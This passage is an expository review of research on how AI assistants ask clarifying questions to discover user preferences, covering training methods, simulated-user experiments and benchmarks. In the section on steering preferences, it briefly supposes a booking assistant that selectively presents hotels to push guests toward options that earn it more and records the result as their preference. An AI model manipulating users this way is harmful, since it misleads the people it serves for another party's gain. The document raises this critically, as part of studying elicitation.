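Writers often discover what they want by seeing drafts they don't like. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels the first draft is wrong. The user suggests "maybe a unique tone?" but doesn't know what kind when the assistant asks. The user finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realises that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays restrained.

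Kim and colleagues built simulated users who don't yet know everything they want. Each has a tree of preferences that runs from vague to specific, such as from an animal to a pet to a cat, and can state only those they have discovered so far. A user who hasn't yet thought of cats can't usefully answer "What type of pet?", but asking about cats, or writing a draft with a cat in it, reveals the preference at once. A draft about a dog brings the user closer to discovering it, and several such near misses can together reveal it.

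They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models with a reward for each preference the user discovered and a penalty for long replies. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen3 scored 45.2% on a measure of how many preferences it brought out, compared with 39.0% for the same model with only a prompt telling it to help users explore. The prompt alone made Llama 3.1 worse, mainly because the model then asked questions users couldn't answer.

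The untrained Qwen model almost always revised a single draft, no matter how vague the user's complaint was. One trained version made the opposite mistake and kept offering alternatives. The most successful version switched between offering several directions and developing the one the user liked.

Seventy-five people then used one of three models to write a story, poem or essay. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% is about one person. Some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", but others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

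Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation covers how users discover preferences, not how they construct them, so the assistant can only bring out preferences that a user is already disposed to have. They also assume that users never reverse a preference, and found a reversal in only four of 75 conversations, such as a user asking for free verse and later for rhyme. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks. But a user who happily follows the assistant's first suggestion would also show no reversal, so the low count doesn't show whether the assistant helped users discover their preferences or steered them.

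Showing writers contrasting drafts can also save them from having to name the difference. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, had a model write many versions of a text, found the main ways their style varied, and turned these into sliders with sample text at each end. Sixteen writers found this less mentally demanding than typing instructions. They valued the sliders, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. However, because the sliders were based on the model's own drafts, they would be unlikely to include a style that the model rarely produces.

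### Loosely defined qualities

A user may have a word for what they want without being sure what it means. "Somewhere charming" could mean an old building, a friendly owner or a view of the river. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026) call such descriptions soft and measure softness by how many reasonable interpretations they allow.

This definition was tested with 62 people and 50 descriptions of school essays. Some descriptions were specific, such as having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and others were loose, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Descriptions that people interpreted in more ways also seemed softer to other participants (correlation 0.73). Clarifying a description usually made it seem less soft, but adding a new consideration or a contradiction made it seem softer again.

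AttriFy turns a description into a program that scores texts. After each reply, a language model writes ten possible interpretations, and AttriFy measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, it asks for clarification before proposing a way to score. Between 30 and 65, it makes a proposal and then asks a question. At 30 or below, it makes a proposal and invites the user to add something or change the subject.

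Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chat version that made proposals at every step. They rated the two about equally for helping them express what they meant, and neither was a clear favourite. More conversation did not reliably narrow down what they wanted. Softness rose from one answer to the next 46% of the time and fell 48% of the time. One participant's description began with strong reasoning and grew to include empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings. It became more detailed, but its softness rose from 39 to 62 because each addition also needed interpreting.

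Some of AttriFy's questions made people think. When it asked one participant whether clarity was really all they looked for in a story, the participant said the question "brought out my real authentic reflection". But another complained that AttriFy kept asking whether they preferred ambiguity or no loose ends, which didn't interest them at all. A third felt they were "coming up against" AttriFy's "fundamental absence of taste".

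Participants accepted 88% of AttriFy's proposals, but this is weak evidence that the programs captured what participants meant. Across the two tools, 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of a sample of essays. A user who can't define a quality may also struggle to tell whether someone else's definition is right. Showing the essays that score highest and lowest would help the user judge the definition by its results.

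### Questions people can answer

A question can also fail because it asks for something the user has no way of knowing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in software engineering, using 500 reports of software problems with some of the details removed. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about what was missing. A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Four differences stood out:

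| Answerable questions tend to | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | Can you share the error trace? | In what order do the internal components run? |
| Ask for a specific value | Which version of Python are you using? | What is the best version? |
| Ask for something small | Can you show the problem in ten lines of code? | Can you describe the whole system? |
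| Ask for something the user can do or see | What happens when you run this test? | What would happen if you reorganised the code? |

These are only tendencies, and the effects are small. GPT-5 judged answerability from the text of the reports, so a question about the user's operating system would count as unanswerable if the report never mentioned it, even though most users could look it up. The gaps were also mostly missing facts rather than preferences, but the same advice suits preferences. A hotel guest can answer "Which hotel did you last enjoy, and what did you like about it?" from memory, but would have to work out a theory of good service to answer "What is your ideal standard of service?"

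Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to favour answerable questions about useful details. A coding agent solved 36.8% of the problems after CLARITI asked an average of three questions, and 35.6% after GPT-5 asked five. Without questions, it solved 22.4%. With a version of CLARITI trained without regard to answerability, it solved only 24.4%. Unanswerable questions may therefore do harm beyond wasting time, since they and their empty replies clutter what the agent has to read. But only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable by this measure, about the same share as GPT-5's.

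### Steering the preference

Examples and explanations help people form a view, so the assistant's choice of examples can affect which view they form. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that elicitation "is itself an intervention in preference formation". They cite research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. First-time buyers often have weak preferences, so they are probably easy to influence as well as hard to question.

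The GATE experiments seem to offer some reassurance that talking to GPT-4 did not change people's later judgements. For each test question, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had talked to GPT-4 with the share among people who had only written a description of their preferences. On a graph, the two shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that there was no effect.

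The test was weak. Li and colleagues judged the match by eye and did not measure anyone's preferences before the conversation. The comparison group had spent up to five minutes writing out their preferences, which could also have shaped those preferences. That group had 86 people and the other had 241, spread over three subjects. For articles, the groups had 30 and 92 people, so a gap of 20 percentage points could be chance on a question that divided people evenly. Group averages would also miss any influence that pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

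The result makes a large shift in one direction across most questions unlikely. But GPT-4 was asking about many topics and had no reason to favour any answer. A booking service that earns more from central hotels would have such a reason. It could explain the advantages of a central location in detail, show one dull hotel on the outskirts, and record the guest's choice as a preference.

If elicitation is an intervention, the person asking has some responsibility for the result. Slovic describes researchers who wanted surveys about the value of the environment to work less like archaeology, which uncovers what is already there, and more like architecture, which builds something that can withstand criticism. He also discusses a philosopher's argument that doctors seeking informed consent help patients construct their preferences when they explain treatments, and should do so consciously but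 without dominating them.

Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to support preferences that people would endorse on reflection and to stay within limits on manipulation. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't determine which two hotels to show first. No selection is completely neutral, but an assistant can include a good example of each alternative, say why it chose them, and mention their disadvantages as well as their advantages.

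### Talking to a first-time buyer

When someone is shopping for hiking boots, the assistant should explain a feature before asking about it. Most beginners can't answer "How deep should the tread be?" The assistant could instead write, "Deeper treads grip better in mud. Will you mostly be on muddy paths or dry ones?" The user can answer that from their plans, without an opinion about treads. The assistant should explain only the features that could change its recommendation, since most users won't want a long lesson about boots.

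If the choice depends on taste or feel, the agent should show contrasting examples. A user learns more from two boots that differ mainly in stiffness than from five similar bestsellers. The examples can be more extreme than anything the user is likely to want, because rejecting both extremes helps to locate the middle, as it did for the essay writer.

Some people will still say "I don't know". In the sweater study, this happened after 15% of requests for examples and 25% of requests for explanations. If pressed, they will probably answer, but they may invent the answer to be polite, like the survey respondents who gave opinions on laws they had never heard of. The assistant can try the other kind of help once. If the user still doesn't know, it should pick something easy to exchange and tell the user what it assumed.

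Before the user pays, the assistant should check their early answers again, because they gave those when they knew least. Someone may have set a budget of £90 before learning that they need a wide fitting, and the best wide boots may cost £110. The assistant can ask whether the £90 limit still holds. Because this question could easily talk someone into spending more, the assistant should also show the best wide pair under £90 next to the more expensive one.

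## Training a model to ask

A model may fail to follow good advice about questions in its instructions. In CoShop, for example, no model explained the technical features, although the instructions described when to do so. Developers have therefore tried to train models to ask well, but the most common kind of training encourages models to answer straight away.

### Why ordinary training favours a quick answer

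Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues point out in *STaR-GATE* (2024) that RLHF teaches a model to write the best single reply using only what the user has already said. They cite earlier research that linked RLHF to fewer follow-up questions.

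The weekend hotel example shows why this might happen. Suppose one reply recommends a quiet hotel, which scores 0.4 on average, and another asks whether quiet matters most. The question scores 0 on its own because it includes no recommendation, but it leads to one that scores 0.7. A rater who sees only the two replies has to imagine the rest of the conversation to give the question any credit. A recommendation that happens to suit the rater will also look excellent, even if it would be wrong for most guests.

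Longer conversations make it harder to tell which questions were good. If an assistant asks five questions and then finds the right hotel, a single score at the end doesn't show which of the five helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### Keeping the conversations that worked

STaR-GATE deals with the delay by judging a whole conversation on the answer it makes possible. It uses three language models. The questioner, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, is given a request but no information about the user. A second model plays the user, based on a short life story. The third, GPT-4, is given both the request and the life story and writes an ideal answer. One user was an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes, and one request was for help preparing for a job interview.

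Each round of training has four steps:

1. The questioner holds ten conversations with each user about each request, asking up to three questions in each.
2. The program calculates how likely the original model would be to write the ideal answer after reading each conversation.
3. It keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most likely, and the questioner adds a final answer of its own.
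4. The original model trains on the questions and final answers from these conversations, and the result becomes the questioner for the next round.

A model can be trained to ask questions without anyone labeling individual questions as good or bad. Andukuri and colleagues trained a model on 500 requests and 100 users, then tested it on 50 new requests and 10 new users. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers higher than the original model's 72% of the time.

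Better questions seem to explain only part of this improvement. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, and only 50% after a third round. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to use what the user had said. A version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Another version, trained on GPT-4's ideal answers, did no better than the original model, apparently because it learned to mention personal details that the user had never revealed.

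STaR-GATE discards nine of every ten conversations, so the model never learns what a bad one looks like. Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, keep the worst conversation as well as the best. After a first stage much like STaR-GATE's, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ( β [ log(π(q⁺) / π₀(q⁺)) − log(π(q⁻) / π₀(q⁻)) ] )

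q⁺ is the set of questions from the best conversation, and q⁻ is the set from the worst. π is the probability the model now assigns to those questions, and π₀ is the probability it assigned to them before this stage. As in OPEN, σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The quantity falls as the model becomes more likely to ask the questions in q⁺ and less likely to ask those in q⁻. A second term of the same form compares the final answers.

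Dou and Liu had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once in each order. TO-GATE won 83.15% of comparisons and their version of STaR-GATE won 73.83%. DPO without the first stage won 61.33%, probably because the first conversations were too poor to learn much from. The order of the answers had a large effect on GPT-4's judgments, and the DPO-only model won 73.66% of comparisons when its answer came first and 49% when it came second.

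Removing the comparison between good and bad questions lowered TO-GATE's result by 5.65 points, and removing the comparison between final answers lowered it by 2.12. With longer training, the conversations kept making the ideal answer more likely, but the model's own answers did not improve at the same rate. The method can also misclassify a sensible question, which may end up in the worst conversation if the user has nothing to say about it.

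### Scoring the conversation that follows

CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model on simulated future conversations. Pranav M R and colleagues describe its reward as a combination of task success, efficiency and engagement. With a reward like this, the question about quiet can get credit for the better hotel it leads to, minus a penalty for the extra turn.

A related 2025 method by Zhang, Knox and Choi simulates users who mean different things by the same ambiguous question. It favours the clarifying question whose answers best help the model work out what each user meant. The model can still be trained on pairs of replies, as usual, but the judgements of those replies take the next turns into account.

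Training a model for good conversation in general does not necessarily teach it to discover preferences. Bose and colleagues tested CollabLLM's training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the trained model learned about as much of what users wanted as the same model given only a prompt. It often changed its next question in response to an answer, but it kept asking general questions such as "What is your background?" and "How do you prefer to learn?". CollabLLM was designed for a wider range of tasks, so this result is weak evidence about its value for the others.

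### Learning to ask in sequence

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google, 2025) teaches a model which question to ask next. The method borrows an idea from diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise. It removes information from a user's profile and trains a model to recover it by asking questions.

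In the first stage, Gemini 2.0 takes a description of someone's taste in films and orders the details from general to specific. It writes a question for each detail, then deletes the details one at a time, starting with the most specific. One profile listed genres, themes and favourite directors, and ended with a limited interest in animated musicals. Gemini deleted the interest in musicals first, pairing it with the question "Do you have any interest in animated musical dramas?" It deleted the directors next and continued until the profile was empty.

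In the second stage, a smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns to reverse the process by writing the question that would restore the next detail to an incomplete profile. It learns to ask about something broad, such as genre, when the profile is empty, and about something narrow when it is nearly complete. The profile also records the questions already asked, which reduced repetition and let the model interpret a plain "yes" or "no".

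Montazeralghaem and colleagues report that training helped the model recover simulated users' profiles and move from general questions to specific ones. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that people prefer to be asked about films in general before particular films. Each training example also has a clear target, so training doesn't require determining which of many questions led to a much later reward.

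Every question in the training data has an answer in the profile, but real users have no opinion on many things, so this method gives the model little practice at avoiding those topics. The most general question also isn't always the most useful, since its answer may not change the recommendation.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

A model needs to learn both when to ask and what to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), Li, Wu and Meng reward each skill separately, using a method called CIGAsk. They tested it mainly on questions about company accounts. In one example, a simulated user asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that relied only on a prompt asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with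 CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without it)

A copy of the model that does not change during training computes both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain in natural log probability is 1.10. The program multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores 0.33. "Could you provide more context?" would score almost nothing if the user only repeated the request. Unlike expected information gain, this measure requires the right answer and the actual reply, so it can be used only during training.

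The reward for when to ask depends on a label that says whether the request was ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the model estimates that a request is ambiguous with probability p. Asking then earns an average of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) from this reward, and answering earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above one third. If the model also earned 0.3 for answering a clear request, the threshold would be one half. The rewards in the table therefore make the model fairly ready to ask, even without the reward for a useful reply.

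Li and colleagues added both rewards to a score for the final answer, which measured how far its words overlapped with the right answer's on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o as the user, then removed each reward in turn:

| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
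| Without the reward for how to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

After training only on example conversations that contained clarifying questions, the model never asked one in the test. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the reward for when to ask made the model ask far more often, and the reward for how to ask made its questions more useful.

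Training also worked less well when the model's questions were scored with its own changing probabilities instead of the fixed copy's. The answer score fell to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

CIGAsk still asked too often for everyday use. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset were ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about three in five of the requests it asked about were already clear. It asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions it had not trained on, for 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions.

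Most of the ambiguous requests in these tests were missing a fact, such as a year. To train on preferences in the same way, developers would need an ideal answer for each user, like those GPT-4 wrote for STaR-GATE. They would also need to decide which requests count as ambiguous, and almost any request is ambiguous if people's tastes differ enough.

### Patient and impatient users

In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, to prepare it for real users' limited patience.

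Each training task started from a very detailed description of a photograph. A language model split the description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, could ask one question for each hidden detail. The simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description included.

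The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those that recovered more than the average attempt. This removes most of the credit for lucky guesses. If the assistant can guess that a beach has sand, most attempts will include the sand, so it won't raise any of them far above the average.

One version trained with a patient user who answered everything. The other trained with an impatient user, whose patience p (the number of questions they would answer) followed

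Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

where B is the largest number of questions the assistant can ask. If B is 10, the user has a 16% chance of answering no more than three questions and a 15% chance of answering all ten. The assistant does not know p in advance.

These are the shares of hidden details that each version recovered on new requests when it had one question per detail:

| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
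|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The untrained model recovered 14.8% without questions and 27.7% with a patient user. Training therefore made the model much better at asking questions, while its guesses without them hardly improved.

Training a model with impatient users did not improve how it handled them. This may be because the reward gave every hidden detail the same weight, so it did not encourage the model to ask about the most valuable details first, which is important when a user is impatient. A reward that weighted each detail by how much it matters to the user would be a better test of this training.

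The trained models also stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask. They recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. Their training had always used a fixed number of questions, so it never covered deciding when to stop.

Pranav M R and colleagues then compared the untrained model with the patient-trained one in a study with 76 people. Participants looked at a photograph and tried to get the assistant to reproduce it. They wrote their own requests and could answer up to 15 questions or stop whenever they liked. On average, they answered 2.8 questions and took 7.3 minutes per round with the trained assistant, compared with 4.9 questions and 8.9 minutes with the untrained one.

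With the trained assistant, the final pictures moved closer to the photograph by 0.016 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.009 with the untrained one. These changes are small, but the trained assistant did better in every comparison of pictures and descriptions. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote about 17 more words in each answer. Participants answered fewer of its questions but read and wrote more in total, 267 words compared with 195.

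Real people probably don't have a fixed amount of patience. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had said enough, which would explain why better questions led to fewer answers. The study is less informative about preferences because participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted.

### Learning which preferences go together

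The methods described so far train a language model to ask questions. Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE, instead learns which preferences tend to go together, such as detailed explanations and worked examples, without changing the language model.

CAPE learns these patterns from complete profiles, in which people have stated their preferences on everything in a list of criteria. For each criterion c, it learns to predict a user's preference from what they have said about the others:

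v_c = β_c · z + ε

Here v_c is the preference to predict, and z is a list of numbers that records which other criteria the user has answered and what they said. CAPE learns the weights β_c from other people's profiles, and ε is random variation. CAPE keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single best estimate, so it can estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It uses 15 criteria per task, with 29 weights for each criterion and about 12,000 across all tasks. The language model that Bose and colleagues trained for comparison had 8 billion weights.

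With a new user, CAPE works as follows:

1. It starts from what other people usually want in this kind of task.
2. It picks a criterion to ask about, using either its uncertainty about the answer or the expected information gain.
3. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or says they have no strong preference.
4. CAPE updates its predictions for all the other criteria.
5. After five questions, it fills in the rest of the profile, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer to suit it.

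Another version of CAPE, which sorts people into types, predicted less well but makes the role of Bayes' rule easier to see. Suppose 30% of readers are formal and 70% are casual. A conversational tone appeals to 10% of formal readers and 80% of casual ones, while formal definitions appeal to 80% of formal readers and 10% of casual ones. Before any questions, a new user has a 31% chance of wanting formal definitions. If the user says no to a conversational tone, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are a formal reader from 30% to 66%. The chance that they want formal definitions rises to 56%, although nobody has asked about definitions.

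Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions, with 50 simulated users for each problem. On their scale, an answer written with no information about the user scores 0, and one written from the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Questions asked | Medical | Maths | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
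| The same model with CollabLLM's training | 5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| The same model with reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

On average, CAPE reached 80.8% of the best attainable score, and reinforcement learning reached 68.5%. On the social and commonsense questions, reinforcement learning did worse after asking 15 questions than CAPE did after asking one.

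The model trained with reinforcement learning tended to ask everyone the same questions. On the maths problems, its next question never depended on the user's answer. When two users gave different answers, CAPE's next question differed 39% to 62% of the time. In one medical task, the reinforcement-learning model began by asking eight very different users about hands-on verification, storytelling and preventing errors. Four of its five questions to each user got no useful answer, but it continued with the same list.

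Bose and colleagues blame the credit assignment problem. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million ways to ask five questions in order, and the model gets only one score for the whole conversation. A fixed list that works acceptably for most people is much easier to find than a good response to every possible answer. CAPE instead learns from complete profiles, which provide a separate training signal for each criterion.

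Reinforcement learning worked well for Pranav M R and colleagues, so this result does not show that it is bad at teaching models to ask. Their simulated users cared about every hidden detail, so a relevant question nearly always earned something. CAPE's simulated users cared about only two to four criteria, so most questions earned nothing. The comparison was also uneven, because CAPE learned directly from labelled preferences, while the language model learned about them only from conversations and final scores. Bose and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which a model would use CAPE's predictions and get a reward after each question.

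### What the questions added

In the table, the population average did surprisingly well. This method asks no questions and gives everyone the answer that suits the average user, yet it scored between 72 and 82 and beat reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions raised the score by only about 4 to 6 points, or roughly one point per question.

Most of CAPE's success therefore came from information about what people usually want. The plain prompted model asked just as many questions but lacked this information, and it did far worse than the average with no questions. Current models probably have more of this information than that small model did, so prompting alone may now be more competitive.

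The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Choosing at random scored within 0.01 of the best strategy on the judge's five-point scale, and choosing carefully reduced the number of questions by about a sixth. The connections between criteria mattered much more. Without them, CAPE hardly improved on the average however many questions it asked. This makes sense if a user cares about three of the 15 criteria. Five random questions will then cover only one of those three on average, and the other answers help only if they reveal something about the criteria CAPE did not ask about. BED-LLM's careful choice of questions made a much bigger difference in 20 Questions, where the goal was to identify a single target.

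Whether a gain of one point per question is worth the trouble depends on the task. Five answers take about 13 seconds even with Kwon and colleagues' yes-or-no buttons, and rating your taste for "abstract principles" surely takes longer. Many people would rather get an explanation of a maths problem aimed at the average user straight away, but a patient reading about a serious illness may find the extra questions well worth answering.

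An average gain of five points could mean a slight improvement for everyone, or no change for most people and a much better answer for the few with unusual tastes. In the second case, the assistant could start with the average answer and save its questions for users who seem likely to want something different. This is hard because the assistant may not be able to identify those users without asking, as with the tourists in Park and colleagues' example.

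The population average might do worse with real people than with simulated users. Simulated users may be more alike than the people they represent, which would make the average look better than it is and leave less to gain from asking questions. But real preferences may also be less strongly correlated than simulated ones, in which case CAPE could infer less from each answer.

### Criteria chosen in advance

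CAPE can only ask about criteria on its list. A patient might most want to know whether they can keep working, but five questions about tone and detail will not uncover that. The test could not reveal this problem because every simulated preference was on the list. Bose and colleagues leave free conversation and the discovery of new criteria to future work.

Real patients might also not understand the wording of the criteria. The simulated users could rate a "storytelling approach" from 1 to 5 because their instructions gave them a number or told them to say they had no preference. A language model could turn the criterion into a plain question, such as "Would it help to hear how this went for someone else?", and turn the reply into a rating, but each step could introduce mistakes that the experiment did not include.

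Someone also has to supply the complete profiles. Using the population average requires no answers from the new user, but a developer would first have to ask other people about every criterion. For a common task, that may be worthwhile, because a few hundred paid volunteers could answer long questionnaires once, and millions of users could then answer one or two questions or none. For a rare task, there may be no such group, and the assistant would have to learn more from the current user.

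The volunteers also need to resemble the users. If few of them have a medical background, CAPE will have little evidence about what a physical therapist wants from an answer about back pain. Bose and colleagues warn that the patterns may also reflect social biases. They recommend telling users when an answer relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inference. If CAPE infers from a request for plain language that a patient doesn't want statistics, the answer could include, "I've left out the survival figures. Would you like them?"

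## Checking whether the questions helped

Whether questions seem to help depends on the baseline. Bose and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, and its results looked impressive compared with those of the same model given only a prompt, but much less impressive compared with the population average, which used no questions.

### What to measure

A good test scores the result, records what the user had to do to get it, and repeats the task without questions. For the weekend hotel, it could use these measures:

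| Measure | Hotel example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match with later choices | Can the assistant predict which of ten new hotels the guest would book? | Some choices are habits or mistakes |
| Quality of the final answer | Does the hotel suit the guest, and is it free on the right dates? | An outside judge may not know the guest's tastes |
| Number of questions | How many did the guest answer? | One hard question can take longer than three easy ones |
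| Effort | How long did it take, how much did the guest read and type, and how tiring was it? | People who gave up leave no rating |
| Gain over asking nothing | How much better is the hotel than the one the assistant would have picked straight away? | An average can hide a few guests who gained a lot |

The hotels in the first row must be new to the assistant, or it can score well by repeating what the guest told it. Guests should also disagree about them, because if everybody makes the same choice, the assistant can predict it without learning anything about the guest. The GATE experiments met both conditions. Quality needs two checks, one for preferences and one for firm requirements, because a hotel can be as quiet as the guest wants but have no room on the Saturday they need.

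To compare tasks, it helps to divide the gain over asking nothing by the largest possible gain:

gain = 100 × (score after asking − score without asking) / (score with the full profile − score without asking)

The question about quiet raises the hotel's expected score from 0.4 to 0.7, so its gain is 100 × (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 50. A negative gain means the questions made the answer worse.

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A user who is shown only one hotel can't tell whether a better one was available. Some people like being asked questions, regardless of how the assistant uses their answers. People also overestimate how well they have explained themselves, as participants in the GATE experiments did in their written descriptions.

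### PrefDisco

Most tests use simulated users, because paying people to hold thousands of conversations is expensive. Li and colleagues built PrefDisco from ten existing sets of exam-style questions, on subjects from mathematics and medicine to social situations. They used language models to generate 100 fictional people, select which attributes of an explanation would matter to each person for a given problem, and write a marking guide for each attribute. With 100 problems per set and ten people per problem, this produced 10,000 cases.

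Each model under test answers every problem in three ways:

- with no information about the user
- after up to five turns of conversation with the simulated user
- with the user's full profile.

The simulated user answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. A judge then marks how well each answer fits the user, and the formula above turns the three marks into a gain. Li and colleagues tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the results:

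| Model | Maths (MATH) | Medicine (MedQA) | Social (SocialIQA) | Average of all ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 20.7 | 6.7 | 27.0 | 22.7 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 21.9 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 16.9 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | −13.5 | 35.7 | 29.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 2.6 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | −13.2 | −26.9 | 11.6 | −5.8 |

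The best single result, 40.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, was less than half of what the model could have gained from the full profile. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%, the answers fitted users worse with the questions than without them. Each combination is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which asking did harm could be higher or lower, although people often quote the figure as 29% of attempts.

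The models asked only about one and a half questions on average. Those that asked more tended to fit their users better, with a correlation of 0.445, but when Li and colleagues forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved the fit on social problems and worsened it on mathematics and science. Li and colleagues suspect that models over-correct, changing parts of an answer that were already fine. For example, a user who asks for less jargon might lose detail they wanted to keep.

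Personalized answers were also wrong more often. Accuracy was 65.2% with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after the agent asked questions. About two thirds of the 5.1-point drop came from following preferences rather than from the conversation. The drop was largest in competition mathematics, while accuracy on commonsense questions improved.

Small differences in the answers can change the gain a lot if the full profile barely improves the answer, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. That may explain part of the worst result, −50.4 for o3 on a logic test. PrefDisco also covers only preferences about how to explain something. A model that is good at finding out whether someone likes analogies may still be bad at choosing a hotel for them.

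### The latent-preference benchmark

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested whether an assistant could satisfy every hidden preference at once. They used three tasks:

- The assistant plays 20 Questions, sometimes knowing the category of the object and sometimes not.
- The assistant answers a request, such as one for restaurants in Mumbai, from a user with one to three hidden preferences.
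- The assistant summarises a text for a user with two or three preferences about the summary.

GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. After every reply from the user, the assistant wrote a full answer, and the conversation ended as soon as the judge found that the answer met all the preferences. The assistant could ask up to 20 questions in the game and 10 in the other tasks.

Knowing the category made a large difference in the game. Claude 3.5 Haiku identified 93% of landmarks when it knew that the object was a landmark, but only 18% when it didn't. In the second task, difficulty depended mainly on the subject. With three hidden preferences, these four models from 2023 and 2024 satisfied all of them in the following shares of conversations:

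| Subject | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 90% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 87% | 70% | 83% |
| Pet ownership | 73% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Travel restaurants | 67% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Shopping | 50% | 27% | 17% | 33% |

For summaries with three preferences, success ranged from 44% to 93%.

In the Mumbai example, the user avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini learned this from its third question, after asking about cuisine and then the style of restaurant. Qwen asked about Indian regions, then dishes from one of them, then festivals, and did not ask about diet until its fifth question. Models failed to uncover a preference less often than they learned one and then neglected it later in the conversation or followed it only partly.

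The questions may have contributed little to the high scores for medical care. Mistral's successful medical care conversations ended after fewer than two questions on average, although each user had three preferences. One reply may have revealed several preferences, or an ordinary answer may have met some by chance. Tsaknakis and colleagues did not score an answer written before the first question, so it is impossible to tell how much the questions helped.

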